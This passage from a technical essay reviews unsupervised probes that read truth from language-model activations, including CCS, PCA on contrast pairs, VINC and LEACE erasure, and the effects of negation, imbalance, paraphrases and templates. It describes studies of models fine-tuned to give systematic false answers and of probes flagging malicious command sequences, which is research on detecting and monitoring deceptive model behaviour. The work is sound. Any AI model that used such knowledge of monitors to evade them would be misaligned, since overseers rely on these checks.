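Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional structure in several model families and called it universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 happens to fall midway between two stages of the model's processing. Their results come from probes trained with labels on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact layers may not carry over to larger models or to CCS. The general lesson is to train probes at several layers and test each one on negated statements, because layer 4 would have looked as good as any other layer on affirmative statements alone.

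The best layer also depends on the task, so the middle layers aren't always the right choice. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became readable in much later layers than the truth of statements about cities.

Bürger and colleagues' equation also suggests an advantage of "not" pairs. Inserting "not" reverses both τ and p, so their product stays the same. Subtracting one activation from the other therefore cancels the t_P terms and leaves 2τ·t_G, plus a difference in averages that normalisation removes. A probe that follows t_P would give both members of the pair the same score, which violates the consistency constraint.

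"Yes" and "No" pairs lack this protection if every question is affirmative. The remedy is to also ask whether negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", are true, and to append each answer. This gives four texts for every fact, two for the statement and two for its negation.

### Scoring the four texts together

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) propose two measures of whether a CCS probe treats the four texts coherently. Their data consist of harmful and safe statements about social groups and sensitive topics, so they test whether the probe separates harmful from safe statements rather than true from false ones. They present the measures as a diagnostic and don't claim that using them makes the probe more accurate.

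Call a statement A and its opposite B. If a probe is coherent, "A. Yes" should score about the same as "B. No", and "A. No" about the same as "B. Yes". The first measure, Polar Consistency, averages the squared differences between these matching scores. It becomes negative when the "Yes" texts favor one statement and the "No" texts favor the other. The second measure is the Contradiction Index:

p(A. Yes)·p(B. Yes) + p(A. No)·p(B. No)

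For example, a probe might score "A. Yes" at 0.92, "A. No" at 0.08, "B. Yes" at 0.11 and "B. No" at 0.89. The Contradiction Index is then 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17. If the probe scored "Yes" near 1 and "No" near 0 for both statements, the index would be close to 1.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A probe that scores every text at 0.5 has a Polar Consistency of 0, the same as a perfect probe, and a Contradiction Index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41 for layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy. That is closer to the uninformative probe's 0.5 than to the ideal of 0, so a probe can be fairly accurate and still often give contradictory scores.

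Sadiekh and colleagues also used a control that would suit any dataset of "not" pairs. They replaced each "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the extra word but removes the negation. In the larger models, this shifted Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between the dataset of pure "not" pairs and a mixed dataset that also contained rephrased opposites shifted the same measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. This indicates that the probes were responding to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra token, at least in the layers compared, which all had at least 62.5% accuracy.

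The rephrased opposites were not strict negations. One pair sets "Women are too emotional to lead" against "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Someone could consistently reject both statements, which is the same weakness that "positive" and "negative" have as labels for neutral reviews.

### How much the pairs do on their own

Well-built pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that have no consistency loss and use only the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. One applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. The other, which resembles linear discriminant analysis, searched for a direction along which the differences fall into two separate groups. On the same models and datasets, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, the second method 70.2%, and CCS 71.2%.

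CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. This would be hard to explain if the method depended on checking consistency across many examples.

PCA does reward consistency, however, even though nobody has written it into the method. EleutherAI showed this with a standard identity. For any direction, let A be the score of the "Yes" text along it and B the score of the "No" text. Then:

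Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

PCA finds the direction that maximizes the left side. The two variances on the right are large when the scores are spread widely, which corresponds to confidence. The covariance is negative when one score tends to be high where the other is low, which corresponds to negation consistency. Subtracting a negative covariance makes the total larger, so PCA favors directions with both properties.

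It can still choose badly if one of the variances is large enough. Here are three invented directions:

| Direction | Var(A) | Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) | Var(A − B) minus Var(A) and Var(B) | Var(A − B) divided by Var(A) + Var(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: opposite within each pair | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Topic: the same within each pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise: unrelated within each pair | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

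PCA does not select the topic, but it ranks the noise (6) above the truth (4). The last two columns correct for the overall variance, and truth has the highest value in both.

These two corrections are the basis of Schouten and Bloem's reformulation of CCS. They argue that a direction's consistency is meaningful only relative to how much the activations vary along it. To find the best direction, they put the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts into the rows of a matrix X₊ and those of the "No" texts into X₋. The matrix D contains the differences, X₊ − X₋, and X contains all the rows of both. The version based on subtraction solves

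(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = λv

The solutions v of this eigenproblem, called eigenvectors, are directions that the matrix in brackets stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning. The eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, which here measures how much more the differences vary along v than the activations do. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue becomes the probe. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the terms that combine X₊ with X₋, which are the matrix form of −2Cov(A, B). The version based on division solves DᵀDv = λXᵀXv. Its eigenvalues range from 0 for features that stay the same within each pair to 2 for features that reverse exactly.

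An eigenproblem has a direct solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. Schouten and Bloem compared both eigenproblem versions with 30 runs of CCS on each of their nine datasets. The new versions matched CCS almost exactly where its results were stable, and generally landed between its worst and best runs where they were unstable. On one entailment dataset, CCS ranged from 48% to 94%, while the new versions gave 89% and 90%. They also did poorly on the datasets where CCS usually failed, such as COPA.

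The correction for variance matters most away from the answer word. Schouten and Bloem also recorded activations at the period after the answer, where PCA scored 51% on statements about cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the subtraction version scored 99% and 93%. PCA still found the truth direction, but it ranked second by variance. Anyone who uses PCA on contrast pairs should therefore check more than the first component.

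The eigenvalues can also be used to check the pairs without labels. If the pairs differ in one consistent way, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. For COPA, where the options often differ in sentiment as well as truth, two eigenvalues stood out. CCS was also least reliable on datasets whose eigenvalues were closer in size. A single large eigenvalue shows that the pairs isolate one feature, but it doesn't establish whether that feature is truth.

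EleutherAI's experiments are a reason to be cautious about the negation term. The group used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it mentions "Alice". It trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob", varying the weights on the terms of the identity. In one set of results averaged over all layers, an equal mixture of variance and negation consistency had an AUROC of 0.611. The best settings, which kept variance and dropped negation consistency, reached 0.648.

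This seems to conflict with Schouten and Bloem's results, since their subtraction version contains only the negation term. But Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of data at one layer, while EleutherAI measured transfer to prompts on which the model gives false answers. EleutherAI also calls all its effects small and notes that the contrast pairs were unlike the text used to fine-tune the models. Negation consistency may help to find a direction in one dataset without improving that direction's transfer.

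### When most statements have the same answer

Normalisation relies on the "Yes" texts including a good mix of true and false ones. Suppose a fraction q of them are true, and one number in the activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Over the "Yes" texts, this number has mean q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and variance 4q(1 − q). Subtracting the mean leaves 2(1 − q) for the true texts and −2q for the false ones.

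| Share of "Yes" texts that are true | True texts after normalisation | False texts after normalisation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | None | 0 |

The gap between true and false texts is 2 whenever both kinds are present. But when 99% of the texts are of one kind, truth has only a twenty-fifth of the variance it has in a balanced set, and almost every training text has a value near zero. Unsupervised methods pick out large differences, so they will probably find some other feature first.

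The formula treats the two kinds of imbalance alike, since a set with no true statements also has a variance of 0. Canavan and colleagues' mathematics results don't fit this, because only the all-correct training set did much harm. A possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the model represents many of the incorrect solutions as correct, so its representation of truth still varies across the all-incorrect set.

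Their second experiment is closer to a practical use. The data were sequences of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran a harmful program. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences, and the task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no method that learned from the training set had an AUROC above 0.75.

A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers avoided the imbalance because it was not trained on the command data. It had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. Even with a balanced training set, a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting who wrote the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

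Canavan and colleagues suggest prompting the model for rough labels and then resampling the data to balance them. They add that these labels may themselves follow some other prominent feature.

Another option is to negate a random half of the statements before adding "Yes" and "No". If a share q of the original statements is true, half of the "Yes" texts will now be true whatever the value of q, since ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. This restores the variance but lets the probe use polarity as a shortcut. If 99% of the original statements were true, then 99% of the affirmative statements are true and 99% of the negated ones are false. A probe that combines polarity with the answer word will be right 99% of the time in training but will miss the rare false statements it is supposed to find. Normalising affirmative and negated statements separately removes the shortcut but brings back the original imbalance,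 so the training set still needs a reasonable number of both true and false statements.

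## Using paraphrases

Paraphrases change the wording that a negation pair leaves untouched. A truth probe should be invariant to these changes, giving every statement in a paraphrase cluster the same score. However, a correct probe violates this constraint if one of the statements means something slightly different, and a probe that tracks an irrelevant feature satisfies it if all the statements share that feature.

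### What to keep and what to vary

A paraphrase must be true in exactly the situations where the original is true. Errors tend to come from changes to the small words that express quantity, scope, doubt or reference.

| Original | Looks equivalent | When they differ |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly all metals are solid at room temperature." | "All metals are solid at room temperature." | Mercury is a liquid |
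| "Only Anna speaks Danish." | "Anna speaks only Danish." | Anna also speaks German, and nobody else speaks Danish |
| "Smoking may have caused the illness." | "Smoking caused the illness." | The cause is uncertain |
| "The mayor lives in Lyon." | "Mr Blanc lives in Lyon." | Mr Blanc has lost the election |
| "The firm has stopped paying bribes." | "The firm does not pay bribes." | The firm never paid any |
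| "The results were not good." | "The results were bad." | The results were mediocre |

Many faulty paraphrases follow from the original but don't imply it. For example, "Smoking caused the illness" implies "Smoking may have caused the illness", but the reverse doesn't hold. A check should therefore test whether each sentence implies the other.

Everything else should vary as much as possible, including word choice, word order, length, formatting and polarity. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) contains usable instructions for a model that writes paraphrases. Under these instructions, the paraphrases must vary in wording, structure and length while keeping the same truth conditions and adding no new facts or sub-questions. They must also keep the name of the answer in the same form. This is a sensible precaution if the model might not recognise an alternative name, but it means the name never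 varies.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a shorter prompt, which asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases that preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Avoiding negations prevents accidental changes in meaning, but a truth probe needs some negated paraphrases. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards. Putting "Paris is not outside France" in the same cluster as "Paris is in France" can guard against this. If we leave out the overall average, Bürger and colleagues' equation gives these two true statements the activations t_G − t_P and t_G + t_P, respectively. Their mean is t_G, so the polarity-dependent direction t_P appears only in the differences within the cluster, which the invariance constraint penalizes.

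Adding an opening phrase is probably too mild a change. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a control experiment on Qwen2-7B with five versions of each answer, four of which only added words such as "Simply put" or "To be precise". In a subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of the same answer. This rules out a dependence on opening phrases, but is little evidence about real rewording. On Llama-3.1-8B, the "honesty direction" in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* failed even when only words were replaced, and did about as badly as when the sentence structure changed or the question was translated into another language and back.

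### Checking a cluster

Researchers can check paraphrases at scale by having several models judge them. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two models from other developers judged each rewrite without seeing each other's verdict. The final comparison covered 262 of the prompts.

A second judge also gives a rough error rate. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-5-mini rejected between 1.1% and 2.1% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. If 2% of paraphrases are wrong and each cluster has five, about 10% of clusters will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵). Most of these errors may be harmless. Of the 68 accepted paraphrases that GPT-5-mini rejected in two of the datasets, only 9 changed the intent of the text.

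Random errors in paraphrases mostly add noise. Systematic errors are worse, because if a rewriter always drops "may", the probe learns to ignore the difference between a possibility and a fact. To test whether a judge catches such errors, we can mix in edits known to change the meaning and count how many it accepts. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes ProbVAA, a corpus suited to this test, which contains political statements with paraphrases, explicit negations and semantic opposites.

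Discarding every paraphrase that changes the tested model's answer can remove valid ones, because an answer can change when the meaning has not. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording changed the answers on 8% to 23% of the items, with no detectable change in accuracy. If a truth probe's scores fluctuate in the same way, averaging them over several wordings should help.

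### The VINC objective

EleutherAI built invariance into a method called VINC, for "variance, invariance, negative covariance". It starts from n clusters of k paraphrases each and turns every paraphrase into a contrast pair, so each cluster has k "Yes" and k "No" activations. Averaging each set gives the cluster's "Yes" and "No" centroids.

Now choose a direction w of length 1 and score each activation h by w·h. Let A be the score of a cluster's "Yes" centroid and B the score of its "No" centroid. VINC adds up three terms:

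variance term = Var(A) + Var(B)

negation term = −2Cov(A, B)

invariance term = −(W₊ + W₋)

W₊ is the variance of the "Yes" scores within a cluster, averaged over the clusters, and W₋ is the same for the "No" scores. The variance term rewards directions that spread the clusters far apart. The negation term rewards opposite scores within a pair, and the invariance term penalizes different scores for the same meaning. With one paraphrase per cluster, the invariance term is zero and the other two add up to Var(A − B), the quantity that PCA on contrast pairs maximizes.

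VINC multiplies the terms by weights α for variance, β for invariance and γ for negation. Each term is a quadratic function of w, so the weighted sum can be written as wᵀMw, where

M = α[Cov(C₊) + Cov(C₋)] − β[S₊ + S₋] − γ[Cov(C₊, C₋) + Cov(C₋, C₊)]

The rows of C₊ and C₋ are the "Yes" and "No" centroids. S₊ and S₋ are the within-cluster covariance matrices, averaged over all clusters.

Without a limit on the length of w, doubling w would quadruple the objective, so the method requires wᵀw = 1. The standard way to find a maximum under such a condition is to introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of

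wᵀMw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

to zero. This gives 2Mw − 2λw = 0, or Mw = λw, so w must be an eigenvector of M. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀMw = λ, so an eigenvector's eigenvalue is also its score. The best direction is therefore the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

Like Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblems, VINC needs no random starting point. Laurito and colleagues, whose software includes both VINC and CCS, report that VINC takes less time to train than CCS. The sign ambiguity remains, since w and −w have the same score. EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose between them.

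### A worked example

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the activations contain two unrelated features, each with its own direction. The truth feature has a centroid variance of 1 on each side of the pair, perfectly opposite values for "Yes" and "No", and a within-cluster variance of 0.1 on each side. Its variance term is 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance is −1, so its negation term is also 2. Its invariance term is −(0.1 + 0.1) = −0.2, so its total score is 2 + 2 − 0.2 = 3.8.

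The other feature is the exclusive-or of the answer word and a random word added to each text, as in the banana/shed experiment. It therefore also reverses within each pair, and it has a variance of 4. The experimenter draws a new random word for each of the k paraphrases.

Averaging k independent draws reduces the variance to 4/k, so the variance term is 8/k. The values reverse perfectly, so the negation term is 8/k as well. The rest of the variance, 4 − 4/k on each side, lies within the clusters, which makes the invariance term −(8 − 8/k). The total is

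8/k + 8/k − (8 − 8/k) = 24/k − 8

| Feature | Variance term | Negation term | Invariance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Random word, k = 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Random word, k = 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Random word, k = 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | −5.33 | 0 |
| Random word, k = 4 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

With two paraphrases the random word still wins, by 4 to 3.8. It loses only from three paraphrases on. (With k = 1 there is nothing to disagree within a cluster, so truth would score 4, still far below 16.)

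The variance formula matters in small clusters. The table divides by k, but statistical software often divides by k − 1, which makes the random word's within-cluster variance 4 on each side for any k above 1. The random word's total is then 16/k − 8, and it already loses with two paraphrases.

Much of the benefit comes from averaging. Without the invariance term, the random word scores 16/k with k paraphrases and truth scores 4, so truth scores higher once there are at least five paraphrases. The invariance term lowers that number to three. But if the rewriter copies the original word into every paraphrase, neither averaging nor the invariance term helps, and the random word scores 16 however large the cluster is.

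We can check without truth labels how much paraphrases differ in any feature that can be measured directly, such as length or the presence of a word. To do this, we calculate the share of the feature's variance that lies within clusters. With k paraphrases per cluster, the share is 0 if all paraphrases in a cluster have the same value and about 1 − 1/k if the feature varies independently across paraphrases.

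The example also shows a possible software error. With ten paraphrases, the random word scores 2.4 − 8 = −5.6, which is further from zero than 3.8. A routine that returns the eigenvalue of largest magnitude would select the random word, so the code must select the most positive eigenvalue instead.

### Erasing the trace of the template

Paraphrases often come from a fixed set of templates, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Would you agree that...?". Each template may shift all activations by its own constant amount. Suppose two templates shift the truth scores in the example by +1 and −1. The variance of the centroids stays the same because every cluster contains both templates. But the within-cluster variance rises by 1 on each side, so the total score for truth falls from 3.8 to 1.8. The invariance term then penalizes truth for a constant offset unrelated to the statements.

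EleutherAI therefore erased linear information about which paraphrase an activation came from, and about whether it came from the "Yes" or the "No" text. It used *LEACE* (2023), which removes a labelled property from activations while changing them as little as possible. The labels here are template numbers, which the experimenter already knows. The method rests on a proof that no linear predictor of the label can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every label. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual loss for training classifiers.

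The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the template. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and subtracting the result removes that part from the original activation. With k templates this removes at most k − 1 directions.

Subtracting each template's mean would also make the group means equal, but LEACE applies one formula to every text, so it works even on a new text whose template is unknown. Either method can remove information about truth if template and truth value are correlated, for example if one template appears mostly with true statements. Using every template for every statement avoids this.

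Erasure makes the group means equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative about the group, as measured by AUROC. Suppose the texts from one template score 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and those from another all score 0. Both means are 0, but a random text from the first template outscores one from the second 80% of the time. Equal means also leave the exclusive-or of the template and the answer word in place, just as normalisation does with a random word.

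### What happened when EleutherAI tried it

EleutherAI ran the "Alice" and "Bob" experiments in the previous section to test VINC on 12 tasks. The team also added an optional supervision term, which rewards distance between the mean activations of true and false examples. Used alone, this term gives the difference-in-means probe, a simple supervised method that was one of two baselines. The other was PCA on the contrast pairs, which weights variance and negation equally.

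The team reported results at one selected layer and averaged over all layers. The selection rule came from Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, and takes the earliest layer that achieves 95% of the best layer's margin over chance on the training distribution. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, the rule accepts the first layer to reach 0.88. At that layer almost any weights worked well as long as the variance term was included. The average over all layers showed clearer differences:

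| Method | AUROC on hard "Bob" questions |
|---|---|
| Best VINC settings: variance, no negation term | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.611 |

EleutherAI says only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The team considered the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful because no method generalized predictably better than the others.

The figure of 0.648 is weaker support for invariance than it looks. EleutherAI reports it for every setting that includes variance and omits negation, so adding invariance to variance apparently made no noticeable difference. The comparison also understates what paraphrases contribute overall, because even with β = 0, VINC calculates its other terms from centroids, and the team always averaged the final scores over paraphrases. The team noted that combining scores across paraphrases and within pairs had a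 large effect on performance.

The benchmark may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit from the penalty. On the "Alice" questions used for training, the correct answer and the model's own output mostly coincide, so a probe trained there could find either one, as Mallen and Belrose point out. Rewording the question changes neither, so invariance doesn't distinguish them. A benchmark with a distractor in the wording, such as a random word, would be a fairer test.

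EleutherAI also cites a negative result from another setting as some evidence that paraphrase invariance won't be useful in general. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, the lead researcher behind CCS, and other colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. In one variant, the strong model rephrased each input, and an extra loss term rewarded it for making the same prediction on both versions. The paper's appendix reports no improvement on a selected subset of language datasets.

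However, this is weak evidence about probes. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers say they did not tune each method optimally. They were also fine-tuning a whole model on labels, whereas an unsupervised probe has only its constraints to determine which feature it learns. The same paper lists consistency, including consistency between many prompts, among the properties the desired solution should have. EleutherAI itself thinks invariance is worth trying again on more capable models, where the assumption behind it is more likely to hold.

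### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

Using paraphrases assumes that the model represents a statement's truth similarly however the statement is worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how far this holds for ten models from four families. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order, inserting negations, or translating them into French and Spanish. Because they trained new supervised probes on each altered dataset, a low AUROC means that truth has become harder to read from the activations, not merely that an old probe fails to transfer.

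They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to a text's words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data are public, texts with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

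The probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-false statements, but it fell as perplexity rose. Asking the model directly whether each statement was correct gave an even steeper decline. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly raised the AUROC but did not slow its fall. The effect varied a lot between models. On the true-false statements, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B.

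Perplexity did not fully explain the drops in AUROC, since translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC the most. Negation did not affect the AUROC of the retrained probes. This suggests that when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, the information is still present but the probe uses the wrong direction.

The results count against requiring invariance across strange wordings. Suppose a cluster has four paraphrases, and the truth feature is 1 or −1 in two of them but 0 in the other two because the model can't evaluate them. The variance of the centroids and the variance within the cluster are then both 0.25 on each side. With all the weights at 1, truth scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose a weak distractor has a variance of 0.2, changes sign within pairs and stays the same across wordings. It scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is higher than truth. Without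 the invariance term, truth would score 1.0 and the distractor would still score 0.8. If the model could evaluate all four wordings, truth would score 4.

These objections apply less to ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues chose artificial changes partly because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough. A competent rewrite into plain English may raise perplexity very little. If a truth probe depends on the wording it was trained on, training it on only one wording makes that dependence worse.

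Whether invariance can help depends on why a probe fails on reworded statements. The model may still represent their truth along a partly different direction, and training on both wordings can then favor whatever the directions share. If the model doesn't represent their truth at all, no probe can recover it. One can distinguish these cases with a small set of easy, labelled statements, by training one supervised probe on the original wording and another on the paraphrases, then testing both on held-out paraphrases. If only the probe trained on the original wording fails, the paraphrases belong in the training set. If both fail, they should be left out. Without labels, a reasonable substitute is to discard paraphrases with much higher perplexity than the original, although this would have missed the problem with translation.

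## Varying the prompt template

Changing the prompt template replaces only the fixed text around the statement. "Paris is in France" is equally true on its own, after "Is the following correct?" or as an item in a quiz, so the probe's output should be invariant to the template. But a template can affect whether the model determines the statement's truth.

A language model doesn't always have to judge whether a statement is true to predict the next token. The text after "Paris is in France." may continue with another sentence about Paris, whereas a good prediction of what follows "True or false? The answer is" depends on the judgement. Burns and colleagues say CCS requires that the model can evaluate the text and actively does so, but they add that it isn't clear when both conditions hold.

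Training on a template that doesn't lead the model to evaluate the statement can make the probe worse. Suppose a truth probe gives the two members of a contrast pair 0.9 and 0.1 under a good template, but 0.5 and 0.5 under a poor one. Its CCS loss is 0.01 per pair under the good template and 0.25 under the poor one, or 0.13 on average. A probe for another feature that gives 0.8 and 0.2 under both templates has a loss of 0.04. Adding the poor template to training on the good one therefore makes CCS favor the other feature over truth.

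### Pooling templates in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset, 9 on average. They normalised each template's activations separately, then pooled them to train one probe. Pooling requires one direction to work under every template, but no term in the loss compares a question's scores under different templates.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" measures sensitivity to the template as the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, averaged over models and datasets. The spread was 3.2 percentage points for CCS, 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting, 4.1 for PCA on the contrast pairs, and 2.4 for the supervised probe. Some of the stability of CCS relative to zero-shot prompting may come from pooling rather than from the CCS loss, because the probe trained on every template while zero-shot prompting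 used each one alone.

A probe can have similar accuracy across templates and still give different answers to many of the questions. If it is right on 70% of questions under each of two templates, its answers can differ on as many as 60% of them. Agreement is therefore worth measuring question by question, which needs no labels.

### Prompts designed to mislead

Burns and colleagues also tried adding questions with absurd answers before each prompt. The answers put life expectancy in the United States at 10 years and the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the false answers in its output while its activations still held the correct ones.

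| Accuracy | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| UnifiedQA, CCS | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Average of five models, calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Average of five models, CCS | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The large drop occurred only in UnifiedQA, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods. They did find some sign of imitation, since many of the tokens UnifiedQA then rated most probable were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. The test shows that a probe can keep working when a prompt disrupts the model's output, but it is weak evidence about models that output falsehoods despite representing the truth.

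Stronger prompts in later experiments disrupted the outputs much more. The experimenters trained CCS on ordinary prompts and tested it on altered ones. In the best case, adding "What is the incorrect answer?" before the question lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 85% to 27%, while CCS's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. CCS and the model's output disagreed on 70% of these questions, and CCS was right in 86% of the disagreements. On ordinary prompts they disagreed on 24% of questions, and CCS was right only 51% of the time when they did, so a disagreement alone doesn't indicate that the output is false.

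However, a request for the incorrect answer arguably reverses the truth constraint. If the prompt asks for the incorrect answer to "Are cats mammals?", then "No" is the right response. A probe that tracked whether the response was right would reverse its scores, and its accuracy against the original labels would fall far below 50%. CCS kept tracking the answer to the original question, and the experimenters suggest that perhaps it ignored the added text. That could be useful for detecting false outputs, but a template like this doesn't belong in a set of templates that should all receive the same score.

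Mentioning one of the options before the question is a fairer test of invariance, because it leaves the correct answer unchanged. On DeBERTa, a prefix that mentioned the wrong option lowered the accuracy of every method, including CCS and a supervised probe, to below 31%.

### Three ways to ask the same question

The templates a practitioner would naturally write can also give different results. Farquhar and colleagues tested three of them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template contains a question, a possible answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" template adds instructions at the start to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" template instead describes a Professor Smith who received those instructions.

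On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods did worse with the default template than with either of the others, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. The pattern was less consistent on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on T5-11B most accuracies were near chance whatever the template. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details, and that there is no principled way to choose the best template.

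A repeat of the experiment by Laurito and colleagues helps to locate the problem. They used CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims, with Mistral-7B:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three templates, so the default template hadn't removed the information about truth. The added instructions probably made truth more prominent, which matters to a method that searches for prominent features. Cluster normalisation changed CCS's accuracy by at most 0.01, as expected if no distracting feature was responsible. Most of the gain came without Professor Smith, so it didn't depend on introducing a character.

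This helps explain the effect of the wording, but it doesn't answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection about choosing a template. Someone without labels can see that the probes give different answers but can't measure which one is more accurate.

Pooling templates doesn't reliably solve this either. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several and found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about a passage, for two of the three models, and slightly better on film reviews with Chinchilla and on topic classification with T5-11B. Most other results were about the same.

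### Bare statements and explicit questions

All three TruthfulQA templates contain a request for a judgement. Poulis and colleagues compared prompts with and without such a request. They trained supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using either the statement alone ("The city of Paris is in France.") or the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Their factual retrieval tasks used statements about the locations of cities, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Other tasks required counting cities or checking arithmetic.

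The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 when their directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For factual retrieval, the probes for bare statements and for explicit questions had a similarity near 0. When a probe trained on bare statements was applied to explicit questions, its AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers for the affirmative and negated city statements. It was consistently much lower for the counting tasks, and on arithmetic it fell but did not collapse.

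By contrast, the probes for different explicit questions were closely aligned, even though one question asked for a "TRUE or FALSE" answer and another asked whether the model was "able to evaluate" the statement.

Explicit questions also improved transfer from arithmetic to factual retrieval at layer 25. For probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, they raised the average AUROC from 0.96 on bare statements to 1.0. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly between bare statements but reached 0.96 with explicit questions. An arithmetic-specific question helped less than the general ones. In the Gemma models, the improvement was larger for probes trained on counting, so the benefit may depend on the model family.

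In one control experiment, replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." also moved the probe's direction, but by less, and didn't improve transfer in the same way. In another, removing "Answer:" from the end of the explicit question brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. The question alone was therefore not enough to produce the larger shift, even though the model had already processed it when it reached the statement.

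This leaves open what the probes detect at "Answer:". At that token the model is about to produce its reply, which for a true statement is "Yes" or "True". The probes might track the upcoming reply rather than truth, which would also explain why the explicit questions gave such similar directions. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze the models' outputs. Adding a template such as "Is the following wrong?", where a true statement calls for "No", could separate the two explanations.

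An unsupervised method may not find the property that the prompt explicitly asks about. Canavan and colleagues asked about various properties of comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from almost every method matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

### What different directions cost a shared probe

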